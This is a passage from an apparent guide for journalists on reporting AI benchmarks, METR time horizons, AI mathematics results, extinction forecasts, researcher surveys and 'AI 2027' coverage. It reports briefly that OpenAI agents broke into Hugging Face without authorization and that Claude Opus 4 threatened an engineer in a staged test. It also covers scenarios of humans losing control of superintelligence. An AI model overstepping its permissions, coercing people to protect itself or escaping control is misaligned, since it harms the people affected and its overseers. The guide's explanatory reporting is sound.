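A computer check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, but it can't establish that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, or that the result is new. The Erdős solutions credited to GPT-5 could all have passed such a check, because they were correct proofs by other people.

The number of attempts matters too. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The 372 it solved or made progress on are about 9% of the total. A story that leaves out the single prompts overstates how much help the model had, and leaving out the 4,000 problems makes the model sound far more reliable than it was. Chen reports that each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If that estimate excludes failed attempts, and each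 of those used about as much, the total per success was nearly eleven times higher.

Outsiders couldn't run the model, and Constantin (2026) said so in the headline of *OpenAI maths release*. The article also quoted the mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. The score is usually the percentage a system gets right on those particular tasks under the tester's conditions, which include the tools, number of attempts and computing power the system had. A newer model may score higher partly because its tester gave it more tools, attempts or computing power.

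Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. For *n* independent questions and a true success rate *p*, the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 questions and a success rate of 70%, that is about 4.6 percentage points, so a two-point lead is not enough to report that one company has overtaken another. The formula does not account for marking errors or for questions whose answers were in the model's training data.

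Even a large, real gain is hard to translate into everyday terms. Gregory Lewis (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or almost none. Doubling a test score from 40% to 80% doesn't mean a model is twice as capable, just as doubling an exam mark doesn't mean a student knows twice as much history.

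### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's time horizon is meant to put AI progress on a scale that people can picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR's researchers time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then run a model on the same tasks. The model usually does well on tasks that take people minutes and worse on tasks that take them days. The researchers fit a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

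*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and β describes how sharply *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction in the brackets is 1 and *P* is one half.

In November 2026 METR reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Between those dates, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example that opens AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. METR changed its tasks over this period, so the three figures don't all come from the same test.

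A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. A common mistake is to report that the model can work unaided for 27 hours. This leaves out the failure rate and confuses the person's working time with the model's, which the horizon doesn't measure. The model may finish such a task much faster than a person, or run for longer.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of 50% matters. Suppose β is 1. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 20% of the time on tasks that take them 108 hours. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the shorter figure. Someone who can easily recognize a correct answer might accept the longer one and run the model repeatedly.

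Reporters also misread the trend. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling. In the same made-up example, doubling the horizon to 54 hours would raise the model's success rate on 27-hour tasks from 50% to 67%, and on one-hour tasks from 96% to 98%. Neither success rate doubles, though the change would matter a great deal to anyone with 27-hour tasks. The seven-month figure is also out of date, because METR's November report put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

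The measurement becomes more limited as models improve. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so researchers needed longer ones to measure stronger models. By April, Lee (2026) was suggesting in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon." METR has since extended the measurement's range with harder tasks, but a model that completes nearly every task in a test can still have a horizon well beyond what the test can measure.

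The tasks are also mostly software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires further assumptions about other kinds of work and about tasks without clear answers. An accurate sentence for a general reader would be: "On a set of mostly software tasks, the best public models succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person 27 hours."

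### Doubts that have gone out of date

Skeptical stories need the same checks. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) presented the Erdős blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". But the blunder was an executive's false description of what a model had done, which is evidence about OpenAI's care with public claims and only weak evidence about how fast its models would improve. Olson also wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet", which understates the value of a search that found papers Bloom had missed.

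In October 2025 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought AI was most immediately useful for speeding up tedious jobs such as literature searches (The Decoder). That was a reasonable view of the models he knew. But by August 2026 decades-old Erdős problems were being solved at a rate of several a month, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. An article that repeated Tao's view in December 2026 without the date would badly mislead readers.

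AI systems solved much harder problems that autumn. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. This means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a large matrix, although a short one exists for the similar-looking determinant. Both proofs came with versions for the proof-checking software Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades. A model unavailable to the public had found the argument, and the formal version passed computer checks, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026),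 on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

Reporters still need to be precise about results like these. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. It would have been wrong to report either that AI had solved the prize problem or that it had contributed nothing to it. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

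A claim that AI can't do something should include the model's name and the date of the test. One verified success proves that a system can do a task at least once, but a failure shows only that a particular model failed with particular tools and instructions. A newer model or a better prompt may succeed. "AI can't do this" should therefore usually become "the three models we tested in November failed to do this".

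### Strong at proofs, weaker at office work

Reporters would also have been wrong to distrust every skeptic because of the mathematics. On November 17, 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task.

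OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to doubt a company's results when a model has graded its own work.

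Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, and many employers pay for work at that level, so "AI fails at every real job" would still be a bad headline. The tasks came from one research organization with its own standards for good work, so the result may not carry over to a law firm or a call center. A score of 82% also doesn't mean that a model can do 82% of an employee's job.

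AI models have settled famous conjectures but fallen short on a staff assignment. The most likely explanation is that mathematicians can verify proofs easily. Anthropic notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. A model can produce many bad proofs before a good one, and software will reject the bad ones. No software can reliably decide which of a report's findings matters most, so Epoch's staff had to judge each attempt themselves.

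### The eighteen pitfalls, four years on

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) is the best-known checklist for this kind of reporting. It draws on more than 50 stories from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Kapoor and Narayanan published it on September 30, 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release and before nearly everything discussed above.

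| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with humans | Attributing agency to AI; suggestive images; comparison with human intelligence; comparison with human skills |
| Exaggerated or incorrect claims | Hyperbole; loose comparison with historical transformations; unjustified claims about the future; false claims about progress; misreporting a study; deep-sounding terms for banal actions |
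| Trusting people with a stake | Treating company staff as neutral; repeating publicity language |
| Missing limitations | Leaving them out; playing them down; presenting critics as mere "skeptics"; ignoring human labor; numbers without caveats; calling AI inscrutable |

The accompanying essay, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, examines three news stories. In 2019 the *Times* ran a 1,500-word feature on Bakpax, an educational product, that relied almost entirely on company spokespeople. The essay's annotated copy marks 19 problems, including the neglect of teachers who developed and digitized the assignments. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. A 2019 CNN story led with AI's success at diagnosing disease, although the study it covered found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. A 2021 *Financial Times* story about software for supervising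 remote exams quoted almost nobody except the software's creators.

The most frequent faults in Kapoor and Narayanan's sample included attributing agency to AI, exaggerating, repeating publicity terms and leaving out limitations, according to CASW. Because the two were looking for recurring faults, their examples can't show how common each one is across the press.

The entries about evidence and sourcing have aged best, and editors could still use them unchanged in 2026. Vicsek and colleagues later found that stories citing only sources with a stake in the technology were far more likely to stress benefits. The warning about numbers without caveats applies to any story that reports a 27-hour time horizon without the 50% success rate it is based on. The warning about human labor applies to the enzyme stories that left out the laboratory scientists.

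The entries in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* that have aged worst are those on human comparison. The essay objects to describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision, or suggesting that they soon might. That was good advice for stories about grading software, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone authorizing it, and a reporter who avoided saying so would have got the story wrong. The essay also objects to comparing AI with human skills because, it says, AI tools work only in a narrow range of settings. By 2026, both METR's time horizons and Epoch's test relied on such comparisons. They are useful when the story names the task and the people, and gives the conditions under which the people and the AI worked.

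The advice on inscrutability was partly right. Calling AI a "black box" can still let developers avoid responsibility for their design choices, as Kapoor and Narayanan feared. But developers do have trouble explaining why their models behave as they do, and reporters should say so while still holding the companies responsible.

Hyperbole is still a fault, though evidence now sometimes supports the word "groundbreaking". In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called that result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The eighteen pitfalls don't include underestimating AI, so an updated list would need a nineteenth for reporters who say AI can't do something because an older model couldn't.

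## Explaining forecasts of superintelligence and probabilities of extinction

Outsiders can eventually test a claim about what an AI system does today. A forecast that AI will kill everyone is harder to check because it concerns something that has never happened and could happen only once. Outlets sometimes reduce such a forecast to a bare percentage. In September 2026, the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave Evan Hubinger's estimate without a time frame. The summary of The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* also left out the time frame for the estimate by Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, of at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

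### What 10% means for something that can happen only once

A probability of human extinction expresses a person's degree of belief. Someone who says 10% thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. A weather service can check its forecasts of a 10% chance of rain by counting how many of those days were wet, but nobody has a comparable record for extinction. Two well-informed people can therefore give different probabilities without either having misread a measurement.

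Waiting won't settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the outcome only weakly favors the second, by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. If humanity went extinct instead, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

Bareis and colleagues take this as a reason for suspicion. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, and that people can only judge their plausibility by examining the assumptions behind them. Katja Grace, who runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it is already acting on a guess about its harms and benefits, and she would rather have the guesses of many informed people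 than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also says the numbers are rough and people shouldn't act on them as if they were reliable. A reporter can accept both positions by presenting the number as a summary of someone's argument and then giving the argument.

### What a story has to give with the number

In a September 2026 essay for editors, Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, asks what a forecast has to include before anyone can assess it. His occasion was the warning by the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which he feared people would repeat as a date. Most of what he asks for fits in a few sentences of a news story:

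- The event. A major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction are different outcomes, and evidence that AI could cause the first doesn't establish a probability for the last.
- The date. A forecast of dangerous capabilities by 2030 is also much weaker than a forecast that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard, and that everyone will be dead by then.
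- The conditions. Some people mean the chance if companies build superintelligence, and others mean the chance all told, including the possibility that nobody builds it.
- The reasoning. Readers should learn whether the number came out of a specified model or is a personal judgment.
- What would change the forecaster's mind. Someone who can't name any observation that would move the number up or down is reporting a mood.

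The meaning of a probability of extinction depends heavily on the period it covers. The figures in the next few paragraphs are invented to show the arithmetic. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10% and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. If the chance is 10% over a century, the annual risk is about 0.105%, a tenth as much. Someone who believed in the higher annual risk and expected it to last a hundred years would put the chance of extinction over the century at about 65%. Two people who both say "10%" can therefore disagree greatly if they mean different periods. Constant risk is a simplification, because most people who worry about superintelligence expect the danger to be concentrated in the years when it arrives.

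Asking two people to explain their forecasts can show exactly where they disagree. One way is to have them break the forecast into steps and give the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence by the chosen date | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| If so, humans lose control of it | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| If so, everyone dies | 0.5 | 0.05 |
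| All three | 10% | 0.9% |

The second forecaster thinks superintelligence is far more likely than the first does, but gives a probability of extinction eleven times lower. Most of the gap comes from the last step, whether losing control of such a system would kill everybody, where their estimates differ by a factor of ten. A reporter who had asked only about superintelligence would have presented the second forecaster as the more alarmed. A reporter who sees each step can then ask why losing control would usually kill everybody, or usually not.

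Davila Montenegro warns that the uncertainties in a chain like this may be linked, in which case multiplying separate guesses gives the wrong answer. The same facts about an AI system might make both losing control and failing to recover more likely. A long chain can make almost anything look improbable, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%. A single chain also covers only one route to disaster.

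### What researchers said in 2023

The survey that reporters cite most often is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people answered. The results are now dated, since GPT-4 was new at the time, but they remain the most detailed account of how the answers depend on the question asked.

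Each respondent got one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

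The median is the middle answer and the mean is the average, so a few very high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If five people answered 0, 1, 5, 20 and 90%, for example, the median would be 5% and the mean 23.2%, although only one of them answered above 20%. A newspaper could therefore take figures from 5% to 19.4% from the table and quote Grace and colleagues accurately. The median is a better guide to a typical researcher's view. The mean reflects the answers of a very worried minority, but reporters can convey that concern directly by writing that, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

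The second row's higher median is odd, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone leaves out "disempowerment", the part of the question in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future.

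Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a combined answer of 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. People who named a year for a given probability expected machines to reach this level in about 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a given year expected it in about 34. Grace and colleagues also mention research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

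The survey also contains something close to a forecast of superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines being able to do every task better than people, and a 60% chance within 30 years. A reporter who gives 2047 as the date for superintelligence is quoting the survey's date for the earlier milestone.

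### The people who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers with working email addresses took part. If those who worry about extinction were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern.

Grace's defense in the AI Impacts FAQ is fairly strong. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the organizers offered payment, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%, so people strongly worried about AI can't account for the figure.

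She accepts that some researchers didn't respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested this might explain a tenth of the non-responses, though she doubts the share was that high. Suppose it was, that all of those researchers would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The true median would then be roughly the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was still 5%. This result depends on the assumption about the other non-respondents, which nobody can fully check.

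A skeptic could use Grace's best evidence to argue that if people who have barely thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be less an expert finding than a round number people choose to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. This doesn't show that the real number is near zero, because unfamiliarity with the arguments could push estimates either way. Grace's survey does refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which she considers one of its main uses.

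Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the first question in the table to people attending an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who attend an event about existential risk are not a representative sample of any wider group. The wording also differed slightly, and the audience answered more than two years after the researchers. The headline "Survey finds 50% chance of AI catastrophe" would be true of that audience but would not tell readers what anyone else thinks.

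In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 survey, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Support for slowing down may have grown, but the two surveys asked different questions. Such support also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, since someone who sees a 1% chance of it might reasonably favor slowing down, and so might someone worried only about jobs.

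### A forecast with its terms attached

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, avoids several of these problems by defining its questions tightly. It put them to a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives answers collected between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The event was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' median answers depended on how fast AI advances by 2030:

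| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute describes the difference between the two as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

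This is much better material for a news story than a bare "p(doom)" because it specifies an event, three dates and a condition, and includes the forecasters' reasons. Both optimists and pessimists thought that rapid progress would raise the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. A reporter could still misreport this as a forecast of extinction, although such a catastrophe would leave more than seven billion people alive.

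The same panel shows how much a forecast depends on the event chosen. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35%. In the same month, experts on the panel put the chance of a different AI disaster by 2050 at 1%.

### How the forecasters have done

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but researchers can check forecasts of AI progress every year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI progress forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever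 company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

In all of Todd's examples, forecasters underestimated AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most on his panel, and the score reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd credits AI with solving one in September 2026.

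Other evidence is more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were also fairly close, though the forecast for a fourth, on cybersecurity, was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions of 352 researchers in Grace's first survey with what had happened six years later, and judged them on the whole "just right". So experts don't always underestimate the pace of progress, though they did in a period when it sped up. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last.

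The misses Todd lists are also less independent than they look. Benchmark scores, revenue and progress in mathematics all depend on how good the models are, so one surprise about the models made dozens of forecasts wrong at once. The forecasters did better on economic growth and employment, which matter a good deal to newspaper readers. Most expected AI to have no large effect on either by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

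This forecasting record bears directly on the first step in a chain like the one above, the arrival of superintelligence, and people who dismissed early dates as hype should take it seriously. It doesn't test the later steps. A chief executive who was right about coding in 2026 has shown some skill at predicting what his own company will build, but that gives him no special authority on whether humans would lose control of superintelligence, whether he says they would or they wouldn't.

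Faster progress is still indirectly relevant, because experts on the panel thought it would make a catastrophe more likely. Their median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. An expert who shared those estimates, treated slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the last 18 months persuaded this expert to raise the 20% to 60%, the overall risk would become 6.8%. The expert would then have good reason to worry more, but the 10% and 2% estimates would remain as untested as before.

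People who forecast AI also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and conflicting that at most half of them could be right. He found the same overconfidence on every question. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not help much. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but researchers don't yet know how well that success carries over to less traditional ones, such as "if this happens, how likely is that?" Most questions about superintelligence are of this less traditional kind.

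### Is it false balance to quote a skeptic?

The standard example of false balance comes from climate reporting. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Another 35% presented both but put more emphasis on the human contribution. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided, so reporters who followed the ordinary rule of quoting both sides gave readers a false picture of the science.

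Journalism scholars such as Sharon Dunwoody proposed weight-of-evidence reporting as a remedy. The reporter has to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell readers, but doesn't have to decide who is right. The story may still include a dissenter, with some indication of how many others share the view.

People on both sides of the AI debate draw comparisons with climate change. Those who fear extinction liken skeptics to climate deniers, while those who don't fear it say the press treats a fringe belief as science. The comparison fails in an important respect for both sides. Climate scientists had temperature records, a well-understood physical mechanism and models they could test against the past, so the Boykoffs could use evidence from outside the newspapers to show that the balance in coverage was false. For extinction by AI, there is no past frequency from which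 to estimate a probability, and expert opinion varies widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

Weight-of-evidence reporting means describing the range of researchers' estimates. A story that quotes Yampolskiy against LeCun looks balanced but leaves out the views of nearly all researchers, since most gave answers far from 99%. A reader who splits the difference will arrive at about 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. A reporter could fix this in two more sentences by adding that the typical researcher in 2023 put the chance at 5 to 10%, that a large minority put it higher, and that 68% nevertheless thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

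Reporting how many experts hold a view is also difficult, because reporters have to decide which experts to count. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many haven't studied the arguments about control. Many of the people who specialize in those arguments entered the field because they were already worried. Climate reporters had an easier choice, since the people who knew the most about the climate were also the ones studying the risk.

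The comparison does hold for narrower claims. The surveys show that some serious scientists worry about extinction, so a reporter shouldn't present the claim that none do as one side of a debate. Nor should a reporter do so with the claim that science has established that humanity will die by 2030. Davila Montenegro sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks but no defensible basis for that claim. There is a real dispute about the views between these two, and quoting people who disagree is the accurate way to report it.

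### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some editors fear that readers will trust a story less if it is full of ranges and conditions. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and co-authors, tested this in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, one of which ran on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India. They saw either a single number, a number with a range, or a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower.

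People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust in the figure only a little and had little effect on their trust in the source. Verbal warnings lowered trust more. So an outlet should lose less trust by writing "10%, with a range from 2% to 25%" than by writing "about 10%, though this is very uncertain", and the range is also more informative.

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), a later study by some of the same team, led by John Kerr, British participants read either a persuasive text or a balanced one that disclosed risks and gaps in the evidence. Participants found the two texts about equally trustworthy on COVID-19 vaccines, but trusted the balanced one more on nuclear power. Readers who had started out neutral or hostile responded most to balance. However, the persuasive text on nuclear power won more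 support for nuclear power, despite being trusted less. A newspaper has no reason to accept less trust in exchange for more support, though a campaigner might.

Neither team tested anything like an extinction probability. Statisticians estimate the true unemployment rate from a sample, and the range they report reflects the sample's size, whereas a range around someone's extinction probability reflects only how unsure that person feels. Disagreement among experts is a separate problem, and probably a worse one for trust. In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people about error margins usually did no harm, but telling them that experts disagreed often did. Reporters on AI risk can't avoid mentioning the disagreement, because it is a large part of the story, but explaining what the experts disagree about is more helpful than just saying that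 they disagree.

### How "AI 2027" became a prediction

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published "AI 2027", a story about the near future by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group thought nobody had written a good scenario that followed events all the way through. In the version summarized in *Introducing AI 2027*, by a contributor to the project, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, speed up AI research in 2027, pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. In one possible ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers.

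The scenario spread widely. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Some outlets reported it as a prediction with a fixed date. An *Inc.* article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opened by saying Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario was not a firm prediction, and the article got its date wrong by about three years and ignored its other ending. Bareis and colleagues describe this habit with a phrase from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", meaning that a claim that began with "if" loses the "if" after a few retellings.

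AI 2027 uses 2027 as the most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive (the mode), not as a certainty. The mode can be much earlier than the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years or never. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2030. This forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while being 85% sure that superintelligence will not arrive then.

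A second round of stories appeared when the group published a new model at the end of December 2025. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Daily Mirror*'s was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". *The Guardian*'s article, which the *Irish Examiner* republished as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was more careful. It kept the word "possible", described the deaths as one ending among others, and noted that the update included no guess about when AI might destroy humanity. But it compared 2027, the scenario's date for automated coding, with the early 2030s in the new forecast, and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

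AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that this compares unlike things. The old date was a mode, while the new ones came from running the model with median settings. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Mirror* also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site was using Lifland's settings and said so. The group published the dates by which each man had thought AGI as likely as not, which allow a fair comparison:

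| When he held the view | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median moved back by two or three years after publication, but a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have inferred a delay of seven. The table also contains a better story than the one the newspapers ran. When "AI 2027" came out, one of its authors thought AGI would probably not arrive until after 2030. Lifland's date had moved seven years earlier in the 15 months before publication, so "expert keeps delaying doomsday" would have been a poor description of his record.

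"AI 2027" is partly to blame, because its title predictably led to headlines about 2027. AI Futures Project also concedes that the comparison was "tricky" because the group hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's settings.

Readers who concluded from the January stories that the scenario had failed would also have been mistaken, given later events. Todd reports that events up to late 2026 had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in "AI 2027", which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier. These findings concern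 the scenario's account of AI progress and do not test the ending in which everybody dies.

In July 2026 the group published "AI 2040", which Axios correctly reported as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. The group wants governments to aim for that year, but the proposal is easy to mistake for a forecast. A newspaper would make that mistake if it announced "AI 2027 team now predicts superintelligence in 2040".

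## Reporting safety tests and real incidents

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance, but an event leaves records, such as the instructions people gave the system, a log of its actions, and the date when somebody noticed. With those in hand, a reporter can answer most of these questions:

1. Was it a thought experiment, a staged test or real use?
2. What did people tell the system to do, and what did they allow or forbid?
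3. Which steps did the system choose, and which did a person approve?
4. Who or what came to harm?
5. How often does this happen, and out of how many tries?
6. Who found it?
7. Who made it public, and how long afterward?

The answers vary enormously, even among cases that produced similar headlines.

| Event | Kind of event | What was real |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force drone, 2023 | Thought experiment | Nothing |
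| Claude Opus 4 threatens an engineer, 2025 | Staged test | The model's output; researchers invented the company, the engineer and the affair |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Automated exercise on live websites | The website and the murder |
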